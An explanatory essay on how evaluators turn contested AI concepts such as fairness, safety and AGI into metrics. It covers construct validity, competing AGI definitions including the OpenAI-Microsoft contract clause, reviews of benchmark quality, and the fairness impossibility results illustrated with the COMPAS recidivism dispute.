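# Agreeing on metrics for contested AI concepts

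## What does it take to turn an abstract property of an AI system into a number?

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and how they affect people. Developers use the results to decide whether a system is ready for release, and regulators can use them to decide which systems need closer supervision. Some results are easy to obtain. For example, a tester can give a language model (a program that produces text) the linear algebra questions from a textbook and count the right answers. There is no test this simple for safety, fairness, reasoning or general intelligence, because nobody can observe these properties directly and experts disagree about what the words mean.

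An abstract property such as fairness is a *construct*, something an evaluator wants to measure but cannot observe directly. Many constructs are also *contested concepts*, whose meaning competent people dispute, often because the word also expresses a judgement, as when calling a system unfair criticises it. To get a number, evaluators use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. In AI, the proxy is usually a score on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a *metric*. The metric is the rule for turning raw results into a reported number, such as the percentage of correct answers.

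*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is meant to capture. Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from it. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Concluding that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert would take far more additional evidence than concluding that it would do well on textbook linear algebra.

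### Four levels

Political scientists had the same difficulty with democracy, a word with many defensible meanings. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, proposed that researchers distinguish four levels when turning an idea into a score. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the scheme to generative AI. Official guidance has since adopted some of the same ideas.

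The top level is the *background concept*, which is everything people understand by a word. The second level is the *systematised concept*, one explicit definition chosen from those meanings and tied to things an observer can detect. The third level consists of the *measurement instruments*, the procedures and materials that produce values, such as test questions, instructions for human annotators, automatic classifiers and scoring rules. The bottom level consists of the measurements themselves.

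Four processes link the levels. *Systematisation* narrows the background concept to a definition, and *operationalisation* turns the definition into a procedure. *Application* runs the procedure on data. *Interrogation* is the search for reasons to trust or distrust the results. Researchers seldom work through these in order without going back, because they often rewrite the definition when a procedure proves too expensive or too ambiguous.

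### From demeaning text to a total

Wallach and colleagues follow one example through every level, asking how much of the text that a system produces demeans social groups. The background concept includes every social group and every idea of what it means to demean one, so the evaluators have to narrow it. They start with the groups and pick, for illustration, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. This choice already limits the final number to those three groups.

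Next they need a definition, and they borrow one from the researcher Su Lin Blodgett: text demeans a group if it has "dehumanizing or offensive associations" or otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two readers could accept this definition and still disagree about whether a particular sentence is demeaning. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) points out that the definition doesn't specify how demeaning shows up in language. To fill this gap, the paper lists twenty linguistic patterns in four families: text can stigmatise a group, cast it as alien, reduce it to a few traits or dehumanise it. The last family includes equating a group with an animal or a disease, and calling for its members to be treated that way.

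Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable that an observer can fill in. Here the indicator is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. The definition is complete only when it also specifies how the indicators combine, and in this example they simply add up. If *n*ₖ(*x*) is the number of times pattern *k* occurs in output *x*, and there are *K* patterns, then

*D*(*x*) = *n*₁(*x*) + *n*₂(*x*) + … + *n*ₖ(*x*), with the last term at *k* = *K*.

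An output that compares women to animals once and people with disabilities to objects twice scores 3. Adding *D*(*x*) over a set of outputs gives the set's total.

Adding up the items involves a value judgment about how much each one counts. Corvi and colleagues' list includes glorification, such as praising a group for being so brave in the face of adversity. A plain sum gives that praise one point, the same as a comparison with an animal. An evaluator who finds this absurd will want to weight the items, and will then have to defend the weights. A total also grows with the number of outputs, so comparing two systems requires equal sample sizes or an average per output.

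Operationalisation is the first step that involves reading the system's outputs, and it starts with choosing who will read them. Sociolinguists are trained to spot the patterns, while members of the groups know from experience how such language works. Crowdworkers, whom evaluators hire online for small tasks, are probably cheapest but may need more training. Whoever is chosen needs guidelines that define each pattern, with examples and counterexamples, and the evaluators need pilot rounds to find where the guidelines are unclear.

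Testers must also decide which outputs to read. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes all such tasks as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Each of these four terms (amount, concept, instance and population) needs its own definition. If testers want to know how often ordinary users meet stereotypes but collect outputs using hostile prompts, they will greatly overestimate the answer, however good the annotators are. An unreleased system has no ordinary use to sample, and old prompts from another product are a poor substitute because what people type depends on what the system has just told them.

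### Checking the result

Evaluators have no answer key for demeaning text, so they cannot validate their total by comparing it with the true one and have to assemble indirect evidence. Researchers have many names for the kinds of evidence, and Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives attached to the word "validity". The six kinds below provide most of the evidence, and the right-hand column applies them to the Olympiad example, in which scores on competition problems stand in for reasoning.

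| Kind of validity | What the evaluator asks | Olympiad scores as a measure of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and the instrument look reasonable? | Would a mathematician reading the problems agree that they call for reasoning? |
| Content | Do they cover the important parts of the concept, and nothing else? | Do competition problems leave out parts of reasoning, such as common sense? |
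| Convergent | Do the results resemble those of validated measures of the same or a similar concept? | Do high scorers also do well on other tests of reasoning? |
| Discriminant | Do the results differ from measures of different concepts? | Do the scores reflect more than memory of similar problems? |
| Predictive | Do the results forecast something outside the test? | Do high scorers make fewer logical mistakes in users' work? |
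| Consequential | What happens to people and practice once the measure is in use? | Do developers neglect other reasoning skills to win at this one? |

These checks all provide evidence about a single question, but a measure can pass one and fail another. Mathematics benchmarks look reasonable on their face, but Wallach and colleagues report that scores on mathematical tasks sometimes correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. An otherwise sound measure can also have harmful consequences. For example, a company that used the demeaning-text count to suppress outputs might also block a disabled user who had asked for help writing about their own life.

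There is no fixed rule for how much evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues ask for more when the stakes are higher, and for another check whenever someone uses an instrument in a new setting.

### Disputes about meaning and disputes about procedure

Before 2000, when its long-dominant party lost the presidency, Mexico might have scored 5 out of 10 on an index of democracy. A critic of that score could argue that the raters misapplied the index's definition, or that the definition itself leaves out something democracy requires. Better data can settle only the first complaint. Adcock and Collier reserve the word "validity" for the first complaint and treat the second as an important but separate argument. Wallach and colleagues instead apply the validity checks to the definition as well. In their view, when people with disabilities object that the list of patterns omits calling them "inspirational",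 their objection is evidence about validity.

In machine learning, disputes about what a concept means tend to get mixed up with disputes about how to measure it, because evaluators go straight from naming a concept to testing for it. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, call systematisation the step that current evaluations most often skip, and reviews of published benchmarks support this. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, relied on crowdworkers and gave only a high-level definition of a stereotype. Workers may therefore disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, and this disagreement about meaning then looks like ordinary annotation error in the data.

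The separation also affects who can take part in the debate. A classifier is hard to criticise without technical training, but almost anyone can read a list of patterns and object to an item on it. Wallach and colleagues therefore expect an explicit definition to let policymakers, users and members of marginalised communities debate what gets measured before engineers build anything.

Two later studies tested this. In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) presented another definition by Corvi's team in six workshops with 23 people in New York. It defined erasure, roughly, as speech that denies a group's existence or flattens its differences from others. The participants accepted most of the definition but found problems with borderline cases. They considered a notice limiting an event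 to women exclusionary but not erasure, then changed their minds when the notice went on to tell trans women to make their own spaces. The researchers also described a system that kept writing heterosexual couples into its love stories, and one participant said this would be erasure if it continued even after a hundred requests. An instrument that scores outputs one at a time would miss this, because no single story erases anyone.

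That is a real contribution to the design of a measure from people who had never seen the instrument. It was a fairly easy test, though, because eleven of the 23 people used AI professionally and the researchers kept the final say over the definition.

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) started earlier in the process by asking 27 people to help define a culturally appropriate image of objects such as a guide cane or a racing boat. The participants were blind and low-vision people in the UK and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Without their input, a language model wrote criteria for a braille notetaker that required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. But the participants disagreed with one another on a third of the images. The researchers arrived at a shared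 list partly by dropping disputed criteria, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape, and this narrowed the definition.

### Is the extra work worth it?

Wallach and colleagues list objections they have heard in conversation. The most serious is the practical objection that current evaluations may have flaws, but they "kind of work and everyone uses them". They reply that "kind of" is no longer good enough once systems are used in more and more real settings, and that without a standard process nobody can tell when two results are comparable. They concede that getting the field to change will take a lot of work, but say any other fix would too.

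The reply is convincing for high-stakes decisions but weaker on cost. Agarwal and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original framework, describe systematisation as demanding and expensive. They tried giving the first draft to o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. Two experts, one per concept, each spent about 15 hours judging the results. For hate-based rhetoric, the expert gave 1 out of 5 for clarity to both AI drafts and to a version the researchers had compiled from published work. For digital empathy, the expert gave the simpler of the two AI drafts a 4. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two concepts and relies on two judges who are both co-authors, but it suggests that a clear definition still takes expert time even when a first draft can be produced with little effort.

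Salaudeen and colleagues partly defend existing benchmarks, arguing that a test that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim, such as one about competition algebra. On this view, people can keep using many current benchmarks if they claim less based on the results.

### Definition, instrument and threshold

People who call for an agreed metric may want agreement on the definition, the instrument or the *threshold* (the value at which a decision changes, such as from fail to pass). People can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others.

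Johnson and colleagues applied the same criteria to the same images twice, once with a human annotator and once with an AI model as judge. The two agreed on 78 to 88 per cent of images, depending on the object. For the Chundan Vallam, Kerala's racing boat, the human passed none of the 50 images and the AI judge passed 17 per cent. Even with a fixed definition, the measured ability of image generators to draw this boat depended on which judge was used.

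Two laboratories can also use the same test without sharing a definition of what it measures. For example, both may report scores on the same Olympiad problems, but one takes the scores as evidence of general reasoning and the other as evidence of skill at competitions.

Setting a threshold is a separate problem. Two companies could adopt the same list of demeaning patterns, hire the same annotators and find the same rate, three demeaning passages in every 10,000 outputs. If one sells a writing aid to novelists and the other a tutor for children, they could reasonably disagree about whether that rate is acceptable, and the count alone cannot resolve the disagreement. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework offers no guidance on which decisions a measurement should inform.

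Some cut-offs that look like thresholds are part of the definition of what is being measured. To measure how much a system repeats its training data word for word, evaluators must decide whether a run of 30 tokens (words or fragments of words) counts, or only a run of 50, and that choice changes what they are counting. A threshold applies later, when someone has to act on the count, and it can have legal force. Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, a classification that brings heavier obligations. Lawmakers can therefore attach duties to benchmark results while evaluators still disagree about what the benchmarks measure.

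## Why do experts disagree about what should be measured?

Two people can agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree about what to call it. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, on problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. They reported "sparks" of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly, AI with the breadth of human intelligence. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, recalls that critics mostly accepted what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

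More test results would not have settled that argument. Such disagreements have several sources: words such as "intelligent" praise as well as describe, people want measurements for different purposes, the property itself can change with the setting, and some parties gain money or influence from a particular definition. AGI is a useful main example because all four affect how people define and measure it.

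### Words that describe and praise

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never stop disputing some concepts, such as "art" and "democracy". He called these *essentially contested concepts*. People who value different things can agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree about whether the country deserves to be called democratic.

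For Gallie, an essentially contested concept must express praise, have several parts that people can weigh differently, and be open to revision when new cases appear. Its rival users must also know that others dispute their usage. Aguilera Briones finds all these features in "intelligence". Gallie also required the rivals to share an exemplar, a case they all accept as a model, because otherwise they might be using one word for different things. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets this condition. The human mind is the obvious candidate for an exemplar, but researchers who start from it choose different features to measure.

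"Trustworthy AI" is even more clearly a term of praise. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found seven themes in how they explained the idea. In some papers, a system deserves trust if people can inspect how it works, and in others if it works reliably, even when nobody can see inside it. A hospital choosing between an opaque diagnostic program with few errors and a transparent one with more errors would get conflicting advice from these papers. Of the dimensions of trustworthiness in an international standard, the review found transparency in 21 papers and safety in only three.

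The papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed also tended to confuse trust, which is a user's attitude, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same confusion in published definitions. One describes a person's belief that an AI agent will help them reach their goals, while another lists qualities of the system such as consistency and safety. The choice of definition affects what researchers measure. In some of the reviewed papers, researchers asked users to rate a system or observed whether they followed its advice, while in others they calculated its accuracy. A persuasive but unreliable system would score well with users but poorly on accuracy. Of the 43 papers, 34 described no explicit way to verify or validate trustworthiness.

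Governments and researchers use the phrase differently too. Toney and colleagues compared the two groups' definitions and frameworks in 2024 and, according to Mehrotra and colleagues, found that policy documents and research papers use the related terms with different frequency. This suggests that the two groups care about different things, but word counts are indirect evidence, since a regulator and an engineer may use different words for the same demand.

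### One model, five verdicts

Definitions of AGI differ because the people who wrote them chose different things to measure. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An evaluator needs evidence about jobs to apply this definition.

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at Google DeepMind, rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers, then uses both ratings to assign it a level. The lowest level for general systems is "Emerging AGI". The level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI is "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached at the time.

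In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors proposed that an AGI must match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted tests that psychologists give to people, starting from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and perception. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts ten abilities in their scheme and calls the theory the best-validated model of human cognition.

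In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at new tasks, and rejected performance as the thing to measure. As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises his argument, enough training data can make a system skilled at a task, so skill alone does not show a general ability to reason. The ARC-AGI benchmarks test how efficiently a system learns by using unfamiliar problems that people solve easily.

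A leading language model of 2025 outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones asked whether this would make it an AGI, and found that the answer depended on the definition.

| Definition | What an evaluator measures | Is the model an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Better than a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks | Performance on tasks | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter and other economic definitions | Economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that it can replace workers |
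| *Levels of AGI* | Performance and range of tasks, rated separately | No, only "Emerging" |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | A profile of human cognitive abilities | No, because it has serious gaps such as storing long-term memories |
| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new tasks | No |

The definition that gives "yes" and the one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, which gives "no", both compare a model with a well-educated adult. They differ in how many of the adult's abilities the model has to match. For a "yes", the model only has to do better on *many* tasks, so it can make up for a bad memory by writing well. Hendrycks and his co-authors require the whole range of abilities, so a model that cannot remember last week's conversation falls short however well it writes. Someone can therefore announce that a model has overtaken an educated adult, which sounds like a high standard, after using only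 the easier test.

Working alone, Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and judged the model, and acknowledges that other people need to repeat the exercise. Some of the evidence is also indirect. For Chollet's benchmark, the best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of a private set of problems, but a competition entry is not the same thing as a commercial language model. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so a current model might get different verdicts. But progress cannot explain why the verdicts in the table differ, because they concern the same model at the same time.

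### Different purposes

People who forecast AI progress have used several definitions, each suited to a particular question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* includes one based on whether machines can carry out most human professions, one on the automation of science and technology, and one on effects on the whole economy. A labour ministry preparing for unemployment has good reason to choose the definition about professions. Someone who worries that AI will speed up weapons research would find the definition about science more useful, because that danger could arrive while most people still have their jobs.

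The choice of what to measure has a large effect on forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Aguilera Briones cites, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. These forecasts are now old, but the 69-year gap between them is still instructive. Different purposes probably can't explain all of it, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply would seem able to do every job. Some of the gap may come from how respondents reacted to the wording.

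Experts can disagree about what to measure without being confused or dishonest. A ministry and a weapons expert could find each other's definitions reasonable and still refuse to adopt them. Experts disagree in the same way about how to measure how much AI speeds up research, where time saved on one task is a different quantity from the progress of a whole laboratory.

### The property changes with the setting

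Many definitions of AGI refer to "human-level" performance, but *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that this is not a fixed point on a scale. People differ in education, age, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way to combine the results. The time and resources allowed aren't fixed either. A model may beat a person who has ten minutes and no internet connection, but lose to the same person with a day and a search engine.

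The paper concludes that "human-level" cannot be used in a theoretical definition of AGI. That may be right for a theory, but evaluators can still make a useful comparison if they state which people they tested, on what tasks and with what resources. The result would hold for those conditions, so two evaluators who choose different conditions could report opposite results and both be correct.

Safety depends even more on the setting. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019. GPT-5 is more capable by any ordinary measure, but it may be less safe, because GPT-2 lacks the knowledge to help anyone design a weapon. The knowledge that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help a poisoner. A model's safety therefore depends partly on who uses it and for what, and a tester who looks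 only at the model will miss this.

A trial benchmark in the same paper tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave replies below a "good" standard 12.5 per cent of the time. Yet the researchers estimated that the potential harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as great, largely because far more teenagers use it. The estimate is rough, since it relies on assumptions about how often teenagers ask for such advice, and it does not count actual injuries. The example still shows why a parent choosing a chatbot for one child might want to know the failure rate, while a public health agency might want a measure of total harm.

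### Who gains from a definition?

Many definitions of AGI come from the companies that build the models. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that this makes agreement less likely, because a company's definition becomes tied to what its own model does best. Its example is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. Amodei pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude can write code about as well as the company's top engineers. Coding is a particular strength of Claude, which would have fared worse under a definition based on long-term memory.

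An interested party can still propose a good definition. Aguilera Briones compares such a definition to a safety standard written by the firm that has to obey it. The standard may be technically sound, but outsiders have reason to distrust it. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how much money can depend on such a definition.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans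 at most economically valuable work", which is almost identical to the definition in OpenAI's charter.

The companies had agreed on a definition but still lacked a way to apply it. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure a system against it before businesses used the system, and what would happen if legal or ethical concerns slowed that use. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to state. OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI and Microsoft from a late one. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Microsoft rift hinges on how smart AI can get* reports that OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that it was possible. Each company's view matched its financial interest, though this doesn't prove that the interest caused the view.

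The companies then added a financial test. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement from 2023. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agreement kept the definition about valuable work but also required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. OpenAI was making a loss at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

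Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but a poor proxy for it. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product with narrow abilities, or build a very general system and earn little because competitors sold something similar for less. The test was also less objective than it appears, because in the wording that Willison quotes, OpenAI's systems needed only "the ability to generate" the profits. The companies could therefore have argued about a forecast.

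In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI again changed their procedure for declaring AGI. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would also last until AGI. The announcement did not give the criteria the panel would use. Naming who decides is useful in a contract, but the panel would have faced the same argument about what to measure.

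In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition and the process for applying it remained the same. Two months later they announced new terms, which give Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts these payments at 20 per cent of revenue.

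Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer has any effect. That is a reasonable inference, since the exclusive rights have ended and the payments no longer depend on AGI. But the April announcement does not mention AGI, the panel, or Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the 2025 terms, those rights lasted until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so verifying AGI may still end them early.

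The companies never found a measure of AGI they were willing to keep, so they made the contract workable by replacing the concept with dates and a cap. The court in Musk's lawsuit also avoided the concept. The Information reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and that they had to decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Regulators cannot always avoid a contested concept. For example, an agency that has to decide whether a medical chatbot is safe needs a way to assess safety.

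### How common is the problem?

AGI could be an unusually bad case. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked at language-model benchmarks in general. A keyword search of titles and abstracts, followed by screening with a language model's help, narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each one, covering the benchmark's purpose, tasks and metric, and the conclusions its creators drew.

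The reviewers found that 78.2 per cent of the papers defined the phenomenon their benchmarks were meant to measure. They judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. These figures imply that about 37 per cent of the benchmarks had a contested definition, 41 per cent had a widely accepted one and 22 per cent had none. (The review's recommendations apply the 47.8 per cent to all the benchmarks, but its results section gives it as a share of the definitions.) Contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were common in tests of alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as people want it to.

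These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. For 46 papers, two people did the review separately, and their average agreement across all the questions was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is only moderate, so different reviewers might have produced somewhat different percentages. The overall picture would probably be the same, because benchmarks with clear and widely accepted definitions would have to be much more common to change it.

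Yu and colleagues found more serious gaps in their review of 210 safety benchmarks. Only 79 (38 per cent) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard. Most (166, or 79 per cent) relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones, and just 14 of those justified the distinction, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. For the other 22, the creators used their own judgement or a language model's labels, or gave no reason. The researchers call their counts indicative rather than exact.

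A benchmark may lack an established framework because its creators were in a hurry or didn't know a suitable one existed, so the lack is not necessarily evidence of a dispute. Benchmarks that do cite a framework may cite different ones. The pass or fail scores are more revealing, because they hide a disagreement about how much each item should count. Like the plain sum of demeaning patterns, they give every item the same weight, so a mild insult counts as much as working instructions for a weapon.

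The reviews also suggest that evaluators often ignore the setting in which people use a model. Yu and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the safety benchmarks used single exchanges with a model, which cannot show how a distressed teenager's conversation with a chatbot develops over weeks.

### Will the disagreement fade as the science develops?

A more hopeful explanation is that the field is young. Bean and colleagues describe the evaluation of language models as a science in its early stages. Older sciences have solved similar problems. Yu and colleagues give the example of temperature, where readings are comparable because the scales have physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. If AI evaluation develops in the same way, researchers will discard poor definitions as they learn more, and little disagreement will be left for Gallie's theory to explain.

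The evidence supports much of this view. Better practice could correct missing definitions, unexplained severity scales and unchecked measures. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about AGI to people who use different definitions without saying so, which they could fix without any scientific advance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* points out that psychologists already had a technical definition of general intelligence in people, and that AI researchers have argued about the term largely without consulting that work.

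Aguilera Briones rejects this explanation for AGI. A survey about twenty years ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, and much better AI systems have not led to a common one. A stronger argument is that more data can bring estimates of one quantity closer together, but the definitions by Hendrycks, Chollet and Google DeepMind's researchers are about different quantities. A perfect measurement of a model's learning efficiency would not show how broad its abilities are, or which of the two should be called "intelligence".

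This argument is convincing about evidence but does not show that the dispute must last. Twenty years is a short time in the history of a science, and scientists can end a dispute over a word by giving each of its meanings a separate name. Nobody argues about whether mass or volume is the true size of an object, because people use whichever they need. AI researchers could likewise report breadth, economic value and learning efficiency separately and stop using "AGI" as a measure. Aguilera Briones accepts that the field may settle on a convention, but argues that this would not be enough for governance, where it also matters who chose the definition and who may change it.

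Splitting up the word is less helpful when someone has to make a single decision. A regulator who receives ten separate safety scores for a medical chatbot still has to approve or refuse it. Researchers can measure how often the chatbot misses an emergency and how often it alarms healthy people for no reason, but how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency depends on what people value. As evaluation improves, experts will therefore probably disagree less about how to detect a harm, but they are likely to keep disagreeing about how to weigh one harm against another. Fairness presents an additional difficulty because some of the rival metrics conflict mathematically.

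## Can mathematics decide between rival metrics?

Researchers have written dozens of fairness metrics as formulas, so they can prove whether a system can satisfy several of them at once. The best-known proofs came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Many American courts use it when deciding whether to release someone before trial.

### The COMPAS dispute

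In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a higher-risk score to 45 per cent of Black defendants but only 23 per cent of white defendants.

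Northpointe, which sold COMPAS and later became equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* defends the program by appealing to *predictive parity*, meaning that a higher-risk score is equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own figures came close to showing this.

| Measure | Definition | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*) | Share of the group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
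| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Of those with a higher-risk score, the share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Of those who did not reoffend, the share with a higher-risk score | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Of those who reoffended, the share with a low-risk score | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe was relying on the predictive values and ProPublica on the error rates, although both were using the same data.

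### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a single equation connects the four measures. In a group of *N* people, *pN* will reoffend, and a test correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. The predictive value then determines how many wrong flags there are. If PPV is 0.8, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of people who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

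FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a test has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50 per cent, so 500 people reoffend and the test flags 400 of them. Those 400 make up 80 per cent of all flags, so the test also flags 100 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, an FPR of 20 per cent. In the second group, the base rate is 20 per cent, so the test flags 160 of the 200 people who reoffend and 40 of the 800 who do not, an FPR of 5 per cent.

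The test's designers could make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up something else. If they flagged more people in the low-rate group until its FPR rose to 20 per cent, half the flags in that group would be wrong, compared with a fifth in the high-rate group. They could instead cut the high-rate group's FPR to 5 per cent and keep its PPV at 0.8, but the test would then miss 400 of that group's 500 reoffenders.

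The equation also helps explain the COMPAS figures. If the program's PPV and FNR had been the same for white defendants as for Black defendants, its FPR for white defendants would have been about 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for Black defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore comes from the difference in base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is *calibration within groups*, which means, for example, that 30 per cent of the people with a score of 30 per cent reoffend in each group. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people who reoffend, and also among people who do not. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups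 have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect.

A few lines of algebra prove the theorem. If a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals that group's base rate, *p*. If reoffenders average *a* in both groups and everyone else averages *b*, then each group's base rate must satisfy *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Two different values of *p* can satisfy this equation only if *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is perfect prediction. The theorem applies to a judge's estimates as much as to a computer's, but it covers only yes-or-no outcomes. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds that the conflict does not always arise in predictions of other kinds of outcome.

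### What the proofs leave open

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, anyone who uses a risk score has to give up at least one of these criteria, but the proofs do not show which one. Kleinberg and his co-authors explicitly decline to recommend a way to handle the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

A longer list of criteria would not remove the need to choose. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if the data for two groups differ at all, a system can satisfy any finite list of such criteria and still violate another. The result is weaker than it sounds, because almost any statistical difference between the groups can count as a violation. Some of those differences will be trivial, and the theorem does not show which ones matter.

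Researchers working on test fairness met the same problem earlier and never solved it. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, they proposed rival definitions of a fair test for schools and employers. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell's *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Darlington proved in 1971 that two of these definitions were incompatible, with much the same exceptions as in the later theorems. One of the two was a compromise between rival definitions, and Darlington, who was one of the researchers proposing definitions, warned that it might satisfy nobody. Work on such definitions largely stopped after 1976. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of them, later concluded that the field had never found a generally agreed method.

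### Is nearly equal good enough?

Many practitioners would accept metrics that are close but not identical across groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR that keep two groups within a chosen tolerance. They found 3,640 with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Even at five points there were many combinations, as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that near-fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but these counts suggest that the requirement is fairly loose.

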